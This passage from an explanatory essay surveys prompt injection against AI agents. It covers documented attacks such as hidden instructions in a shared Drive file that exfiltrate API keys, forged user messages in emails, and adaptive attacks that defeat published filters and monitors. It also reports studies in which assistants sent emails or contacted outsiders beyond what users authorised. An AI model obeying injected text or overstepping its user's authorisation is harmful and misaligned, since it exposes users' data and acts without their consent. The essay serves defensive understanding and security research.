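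### From a translation prank to stolen keys

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to translate into French a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a silly phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat many other kinds of attack but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

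Goodside had typed the attack himself, so it could do little harm. In 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can put instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's model to read them, without using the model directly. They called this indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, text on a page made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to coax users into revealing their real names.

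How much damage such an attack can do depends on what the model can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

That August the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that used all of them. It started with a document that looked like a company's meeting policy but also contained 300 words of instructions in tiny white type. An attacker could share this document to a victim's Google Drive. When the victim asked for a summary of a recent meeting, ChatGPT read the hidden text and searched the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to one another. It then added the keys to the web address of a picture, and loading the picture sent them to the attacker's server.

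A developer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one part of the trifecta. If ChatGPT had been unable to load outside pictures or send data out in any other way, the keys would have stayed in the Drive. But this prevents only theft. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. This could work even if the AI has no access to secrets or the internet, because the applicant only wants to change its answer.

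### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that use the language SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps download every customer's address. The Michigan team exploited a similar flaw in Washington's voting site, where the server ran part of a file's name as a command.

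Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the name for the blank separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

David C warns that people who know this remedy may expect a similar one for prompt injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, but an LLM has no separate slot for data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark which text is data, or train a model to give the user's instructions priority, but they are adding a distinction that the technology doesn't have built in. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

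He suggests thinking of an LLM instead as a confused deputy, a program that a user tricks into misusing powers the user lacks. The programmer Norm Hardy described a classic example in 1988. A company let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to the folder that held the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one entered the billing file's name. The compiler then overwrote the bills, which the customer had no right to change.

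Hardy's compiler could be fixed by making it use the customer's own permissions when writing to a file the customer had named. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. A designer should therefore assume that anyone whose text the agent reads can use its tools. In Maya's case, the tennis club would be able to send email in her name.

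SQL injection also shows what may happen if developers ignore the problem. Hackers first described it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when SQL was already part of much of the web. It took a decade of break-ins for the safe method to become standard. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their software.

### How far the verdicts go

Bargury's attack prompted Schneier (2025) to give the bluntest of the expert verdicts in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He extended this to any AI that may encounter untrusted input or training data, and accused most developers of pretending that the problem doesn't exist. He was describing the systems of August 2025 and made no forecast about later ones.

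Two months later, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan explained why they expected the usual fixes to fail, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Attackers can copy the marks that developers put around untrusted text, and they can claim a high rank for their own instructions if developers rank instructions by importance. A second model that checks the first is also open to attack. Schneier and Raghavan concluded that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs".

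Schneier and Raghavan returned to the subject in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They explain why a drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the money in the till if a customer slipped a request for it into an order. The worker knows what customers normally ask for, has been trained, and can stop and ask a manager if something seems wrong. LLMs lack this sense of the situation, and their developers have trained them to give an answer and to please.

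Schneier and Raghavan write that general protection against prompt injection is impossible with today's LLMs, but that nobody knows whether an immune LLM is possible, or how much of the weakness is inherent and how much comes from training. This seems to be their considered view, although the same essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem." For now, they argue, a designer can choose only two of three qualities for an agent: fast, smart and secure. They say a drive-through agent should be fast and secure, so it should be trained narrowly on food orders and pass anything else to a manager.

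OpenAI, one of the largest makers of agents, broadly agrees. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying the opposite. The company still thinks it can reduce the risk enough for people to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-conscious colleague.

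Experts base these verdicts on the structure of LLMs and on years of failed defences. The verdict on internet voting has a similar basis. In 2026 two groups of researchers tried to strengthen the case against agents.

### Can a model tell where text came from?

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) set out to prove that today's LLMs can't perfectly prevent prompt injection. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "the" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in an attacker's email.

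Suppose someone sees a single representation from inside the model and has to guess whether the text it came from was trusted. If both are equally likely, even the best possible guesser will be wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap, and then the guesser makes no mistakes. It is 0 if they are identical, and then guessing is a coin toss. If they overlap by 4%, TV is 0.96 and the guesser is wrong 2% of the time.

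The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the groups overlap. Raw embeddings clearly do, because instructions and emails share so many words. But a model's output is computed only after each layer has mixed in information from the surrounding text, including the role tags, and in principle the later layers could keep trusted and untrusted text entirely separate.

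Pant and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. As evidence, they compared 300 instruction texts with 300 user messages inside a small version of Meta's Llama model, and found that the two groups moved apart in the early layers and then moved closer together again. This evidence is weak, because two groups can be close without overlapping.

The rest of the proof concerns a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. A model has it if decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its wording or encoding. People can reword a request in endless ways, and developers can train a model on only some of them, so good behaviour on those can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a working attack exists.

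An agent can also have Semantic-Faithful Control and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every command in every email, however worded, would have the property, because its decisions would depend only on what the commands meant. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that perfect prevention is impossible. It does give a reason to distrust any company that says training alone has made its model immune.

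The researchers also tried five known attacks on two small models. Both models refused the harmful requests every time, although the injected text changed the length and wording of their answers.

Pant and colleagues list designs that their proof doesn't cover. A model could process trusted and untrusted text separately, or a program outside the model could decide which tools the model may use. They also mention ASIDE, a method that gives the same word different embeddings depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. They compare the situation to buffer overflows, attacks in which a computer runs an intruder's data as if it were code. Engineers took about three decades to contain them by combining several partial defences.

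### When a false approval looks like a true one

Even a model that could always identify the source of a text could not always tell whether the text was true. Suppose a colleague emails Maya's agent to ask for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent may correctly identify the sender but be unable to tell whether the approval is real. If it ignores every such claim, it will delay refunds that really were approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no rule can therefore stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Abdelnabi also co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection.

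They call the general argument informal, and in an appendix they prove a narrower version. Imagine two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must pay the refund with the same probability *p* in both. Then

chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest colleague = p + (1 − p) = 1

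An agent that pays 90% of the time falls for 90% of these attacks, but if it pays only 10% of the time, it turns away 90% of the honest requests. Training cannot reduce both errors at once.

The proof applies only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it doesn't show they always will. If the agent can look up the approval in the accounts system, the two situations no longer look the same. Designers can therefore sometimes avoid the problem, unlike with the theorem on obfuscation, which gives examples of programs that no method can protect. The two researchers doubt that designers can always avoid it, because attackers can invent any story and each check covers only some of them.

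The proof is not specific to LLMs, either. A human clerk who sees only the email is in the same position, and would normally phone the head of department.

To test how today's models handle such claims, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause said that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply, for example under company policy. In the other, it was neutral. Two filters that Meta built to detect prompt injection could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. However, the filters saw only the emails, and nobody could tell from those alone what the user had authorised.

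The next test gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. When the user asked only for a summary, an assistant based on Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. But it also replied to 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the false claim made little difference, and the problem was mostly that the model did more than the user asked. A version that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%.

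A much stronger attack used one model to write emails that would trick another, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking model had up to three separate series of 15 attempts and revised its email after each failure. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the email. The assistant recognised an attack when the sender claimed that the user had given permission, but treated the same claim as an instruction when it appeared to be in the user's own words.

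The 96.7% figure is a fair measure of this particular assistant, but the assistant was instructed not to ask the user before sending anything, so it had no equivalent of the clerk's telephone call. That choice made sense because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian were studying fully autonomous agents, but many real agents ask for confirmation before they send an email.

Some failures happened without an attacker. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague asked by email for one thing the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one thing they hadn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that any message to outsiders needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear instructions from the user therefore help a lot when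 nobody is trying to deceive the agent, but the researchers didn't test whether they would also stop a determined forger.

### Replies to the verdict

The claim that LLMs can't separate instructions from data may stop being true if someone builds a model that can. A reader commenting on one of Schneier's posts argued that the weakness is plausible for models that read a single stream of tokens, but that other designs seem possible. Merkle similarly overturned the accepted view of secret keys by dropping an assumption everyone else had made.

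In a 2024 essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, Schneier likened LLMs to the old American telephone network. The network carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so in the 1960s a caller who played the right tone could make free calls. The phone companies eventually solved this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier expected that researchers would one day do the same for AI, but he also noted that mixing data and commands is useful, because people want what an LLM reads to affect what it does.

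That usefulness limits what a new design could achieve. A model that could reliably identify which words came from the tennis club could ignore the request for a pineapple. But Maya might also ask her agent to deal with an email in which her plumber asks her to choose a date and send a photo of the boiler. She wants the agent to follow those instructions, so labelling them as someone else's doesn't settle what it should do. A better architecture would answer much of David C's objection but little of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's.

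OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests another reply, that people are gullible too and employers still trust them with money. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Restaurants still let employees answer the telephone, and they rely on training, rules and limits on what any one employee can do.

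The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. People can learn to spot a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its model. A con artist also has to fool each victim separately, whereas millions of people may use copies of the same model, and an email that fools one copy is likely to fool many others. It may even fool a competitor's model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written to trick Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants built on other models. The emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Experts have the same worry about internet voting, where one attack can change many votes.

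Comparing agents with people is still useful because it draws attention to what happens when someone fools the agent, rather than to whether anyone can. For example, a bank that requires two signatures on large transfers doesn't need clerks who are impossible to deceive.

Schneier has also softened his position. On one test, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in only 2.0% of cases. Schneier (2026) commented in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The first claim is stronger than the research supports, because neither of the 2026 arguments rules out every design. The second is compatible with his verdict of August 2025, because an agent that usually resists an attack is still not secure against someone who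 can keep trying.

A "specific case" could mean one kind of attack that a model has learned to resist, but attackers will then look for another kind. It could also mean an agent with a narrow job. If Maya's agent could only read her email and show her a summary, a stranger's message could not make it send her tax documents to anyone. The tennis club's pineapple request might still work, and a dishonest sender might still get a false statement into the summary.

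## Training and filtering agents to resist prompt injection

An agent that can only summarise email is of limited use, so developers also try to make more powerful agents harder to fool. They train the model to ignore outsiders' instructions and add filters that check what it reads and does. In tests, the best agents of 2026 resist the great majority of attacks, but results vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts the attacker gets.

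### How the defences work

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described such an "instruction hierarchy", which puts the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. Trainers show the model many emails and web pages that contain commands, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. After enough examples, an agent asked to summarise a tennis club's email should ignore a command in the email to add the word "pineapple". But because the model learns the ranking from examples, it may fail on an attack unlike them.

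Developers can also use a method called Spotlighting, which separates the user's request from outside text with special markers and tells the model which to follow. Another method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model reads the request last.

Filters work outside the main model. An incoming filter is usually a smaller model that reads each email or web page first and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. An outgoing filter checks each action before the agent takes it. If the agent tries to send Maya's tax documents to an unknown address, this filter can block the message even if nothing in the incoming email looked suspicious. Both kinds of filter rely on guesses, whereas the CaMeL design uses ordinary software to enforce fixed rules.

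If developers made an input filter as sensitive as possible, it would block too much harmless text. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. Out of a million emails, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless messages.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers have often tested defences by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a poor test of security, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, revising each attack in response to the defence. Most of these defences had let almost no attacks through in their designers' own tests.

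In one method, a language model wrote variations on an attack, a program scored them, and the most promising became the starting point for the next round. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its own successes. They also ran an online contest for more than 500 people.

The table shows how often the automated attacks eventually worked. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material out of the model. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

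| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully tuned instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
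| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 95% |

Fixed attacks had worked in as few as 1% of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% against Meta SecAlign.

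The attacks that worked were often ordinary. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, but some attacks got past it by presenting the malicious action as a step the agent had to finish before it could fulfill that request. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to imitate the developer's instructions. The text that fooled the filters often read like routine company policy, and a filter that blocked all such text would also block a lot of real office email.

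MELON runs the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the outside text. Even attackers who knew nothing about this design succeeded in 76% of cases, because some of their attacks happened to work only in the first run. Attackers who knew the design succeeded in 95% of cases by adding a condition that switched the attack off whenever the agent was summarising.

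Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of training to earlier results in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection. Training helped only when the trainers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds they generated.

These rates show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how often that would happen in practice. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much an attacker would need. Their automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. But the people in the contest had less feedback, and on a selected set of scenarios and defences they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still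 consider filters useful for stopping careless attackers.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest aimed at the leading models. The security company Gray Swan ran it, and Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

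Each of the 41 scenarios put the agent in the middle of a task, such as sorting email or fixing a program, and let the participant write part of what the agent read next. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

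Dziemian and colleagues report much lower rates than Nasr and colleagues partly because they calculated them differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the failures before a success. Nasr and colleagues mostly reported the share of test cases in which an attack eventually worked. An attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 1% by the first method and 100% by the second.

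Participants carried out successful attacks at a steady pace throughout the competition and showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could also practise on the same scenario repeatedly. But they couldn't continue the conversation after the agent replied, as some real attackers might. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

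### Newer models

Gray Swan has since used attacks from its competitions to build a test for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report of test results released with the model in September, compares models using 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt and a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for the strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

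Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's filters for prompt injection. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such filters, so this difference can't explain Anthropic's lead.

Fable 5.1 did much worse on another Gray Swan test, which uses an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. Shade succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic switched on its incoming filters. The larger number of attempts only partly explains the worse result, because Shade succeeded in just 7 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier and less capable model, without the filters.

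A separate safeguard complicates these results. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like dangerous hacking or biology, Anthropic's software may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's first test but made almost no difference to the success rate. It may have mattered more against Shade, because Opus 4.8 had done badly on an earlier version of that test.

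Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest new model, also improved.

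### Claude Opus 5, setting by setting

The most useful results for judging filters come from Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested the model in three settings, with and without safeguards. These figures are for the model with "thinking" switched on, so it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
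|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding results, only about 45 of the 8,000 attempts worked, but they broke almost a third of the scenarios. The percentage of attempts that worked is more relevant to someone worried about a stray malicious web page, while the number of scenarios broken is more relevant to someone facing a persistent attacker.

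In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect the results from a tool before the model acts on them. The browser test used Anthropic's strongest protection, auto mode, which adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions. An attack therefore has to get past both the probes and the filter. If each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, 1% would get past both. Anthropic designed the two layers to fail independently, but an attack that looks like ordinary work could get past both.

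In the browser test, auto mode cut the number of scenarios that attackers broke from 81 of 129 to one on Opus 4.8, and from 71 to none on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic's filters have also improved. The company reported that in earlier browser tests, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without filters, 7.6% with its old filters and 1.4% with new ones.

The probes helped less when the agent used a computer through its screen. Attackers broke one of the 14 scenarios whether the probes were on or off. When thinking was switched off, one more attempt succeeded with the probes than without them, which Anthropic attributes to chance.

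Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that users face, a result of 0 out of 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack. That makes the test harder than everyday browsing, where most pages contain no attack.

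### From one attempt to a million

On Gray Swan's test in July, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of fooling Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. If every attempt had the same chance of success and none affected the others, the second figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Rounding explains some of the gap. A true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2%, and would give 2.2% over 15 attempts.

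The rest probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios in the July test resisted every attack, and that each attempt on the remaining one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average over all 28 would still be 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would break the weak scenario 58% of the time, or 2.1% averaged over all 28. Repeated attempts add less than the simple formula predicts because most of them go to scenarios where no attack works.

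In Anthropic's September results, Fable 5.1's resistance to prompt injection varied by task. An attacker had a 4.1% chance of fooling it within 15 attempts when it used a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

The effect is clearer in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but in the test it took 200 to reach 78.6%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting.

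An average can therefore hide a serious risk to a few people. In the made-up example, a user whose work resembled the weak scenario would face a 5.6% chance of harm from each attack, 28 times the average.

Even a low success rate can also mean many successful attacks when millions of people use agents. In a million attacks like those in the July test, a 0.2% success rate would mean 2,000 successes, and Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate would mean 1,000. The real number could be lower, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models and many real attackers are less skilled. But an attacker who finds an email that works can send it to thousands of inboxes at almost no cost, so successes might come in large batches.

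### Reasons for caution about low rates

Any fixed test gets out of date. Between July and September, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its test, and the rate at which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. In Shade's coding test, the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 13 to 27 over the same period. Part of this second increase may be due to Anthropic having started to include runs that its software passed to Opus 4.8.

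Some attacks described as adaptive also had little chance to adapt to the model under test. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on new ones. Anthropic's September browser test used attacks that testers had first developed against Opus 4.7. A new model may resist these attacks because it is more secure, or because it differs from the model they were written for. The computer-use test is stricter in this respect because Shade could optimise its attacks directly against the test cases. Anthropic argues that its tests make attacks easier in other ways, since real attackers don't know how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying.

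By contrast, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attack on an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 adapted to its target throughout and succeeded in nearly every scenario. The assistant used an older model and couldn't ask its user for permission, so the result doesn't carry over to Opus 5 with auto mode. But it shows how much a low average success rate can rise when an attacker concentrates on one target.

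Developers also do much of this testing themselves, and they decide what to publish. Gray Swan is a separate company, but AI developers help to pay for its competitions and receive the successful attacks on their own models, which they can use to improve those models. This helps users, but a model may then resist similar attacks better than new ones. Gray Swan also found that it had left thinking switched on in some earlier runs labelled "without thinking", and corrected the error for the September results. In previous releases, Anthropic had also offered outsiders rewards for attacking its latest model, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the July results.

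In the attacks that are hardest to filter, the attacker asks for an action close to what the user already wants. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around such actions. A coding agent fixing a bug has to change the program, so a filter can't block every change, and it may miss the one that adds a secret way in. Marking an email as read is ordinary for Maya's assistant, and harmful only if the email contains a deadline she needed to see. A filter would need information about her work to detect that.

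## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content

Filters can miss an attack that looks like ordinary work, so developers can instead assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and limit what it can do afterwards. Browser makers did much the same with sandboxes. David C recommends this approach, with ordinary software enforcing the limits. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party".

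The tennis club can email Maya, but it can't search her files or write to her colleagues, so under this rule her agent can't do either while handling the club's email.

Ordinary passwords and permissions don't enforce this rule, because the agent logs in as Maya and can do whatever she can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

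### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. Unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in a single session:

- reading untrustworthy input
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the last item is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a file.

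Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to check any message to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. An email assistant without private data isn't much use, and a trusted friend may forward a stranger's message, so limiting what the assistant can send is usually the most practical option.

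An agent can also change its abilities partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web without access to company files, then permanently disconnect from the outside before opening those files. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't prevent less serious harm, such as a false statement in a summary.

### Three ways to answer an email

Suppose Maya's landlord emails to ask for her home insurance certificate. The email also quotes an older message from a stranger, which contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to send the stranger Maya's tax return. Maya tells her agent to reply with the document the landlord wants. This task needs all three abilities on Meta's list.

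*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares designs for an assistant like this. In the simplest, the model fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside. Working only from Maya's request, it decides to open the landlord's email, find the document the email asks for and send it to the landlord. The stranger's hidden line can't add another email or change the recipient. But a model still has to read the email to learn which document the landlord wants, and the hidden line could make it choose the tax return. A landlord who was the attacker could steal the tax return this way.

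In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation called the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives text from outside. A second, quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the planning model can refer to but can't read, and ordinary software fills in the value when the agent uses a tool. The stranger's words can still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer, so the landlord might receive the tax return.

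CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, also keeps track of where each value came from. The planning model writes a short program, which for Maya's request might look like this:

```
email    = latest_email(sender=landlord)
wanted   = reader("Which document does this ask for?", email)
document = find_file(wanted)
send_email(to=landlord, attachment=document)
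```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may see it. Anything computed from an untrusted or private value keeps that status. This labelling is called information-flow control.

Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might allow private documents to go only to people who already have permission to read them. If the hidden line makes the reader choose the tax return, the interpreter won't send it to the landlord. But it also won't send the insurance certificate unless Maya has already given the landlord access. The interpreter can't determine which document the landlord needs, so it has to block the email or ask Maya.

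### The cost of CaMeL

*How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, by Schmidt Sciences, one of CaMeL's funders, reports that the system can handle most of its intended tasks. Other researchers have since measured how much work it prevents.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the models' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If that trend continues, the loss will shrink as models improve. However, these tests used no security policies, so they measured only the drop caused by fixing the plan in advance.

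Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt-injection defences. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an adapted version of CaMeL that stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had an interest in showing that it performed better, and their adaptation may have lowered CaMeL's score.

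CaMeL's planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give it the format of each tool's output in advance. Planning is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

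The tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe roughly this example. A program sets a public variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret. The program can then send an email if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap, because CaMeL's planning model doesn't read outside text, so it wouldn't normally write such a program on an attacker's orders. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes such gaps, and proved its protection in the proof checker Lean.

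Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical problem when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applications on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent then sends the summary to both Julie and the attacker. CaMeL protected all three agents, but the attacker's text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one to another. To prevent this, the researchers sent instructions and data between agents separately, which lowered the attack success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

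### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

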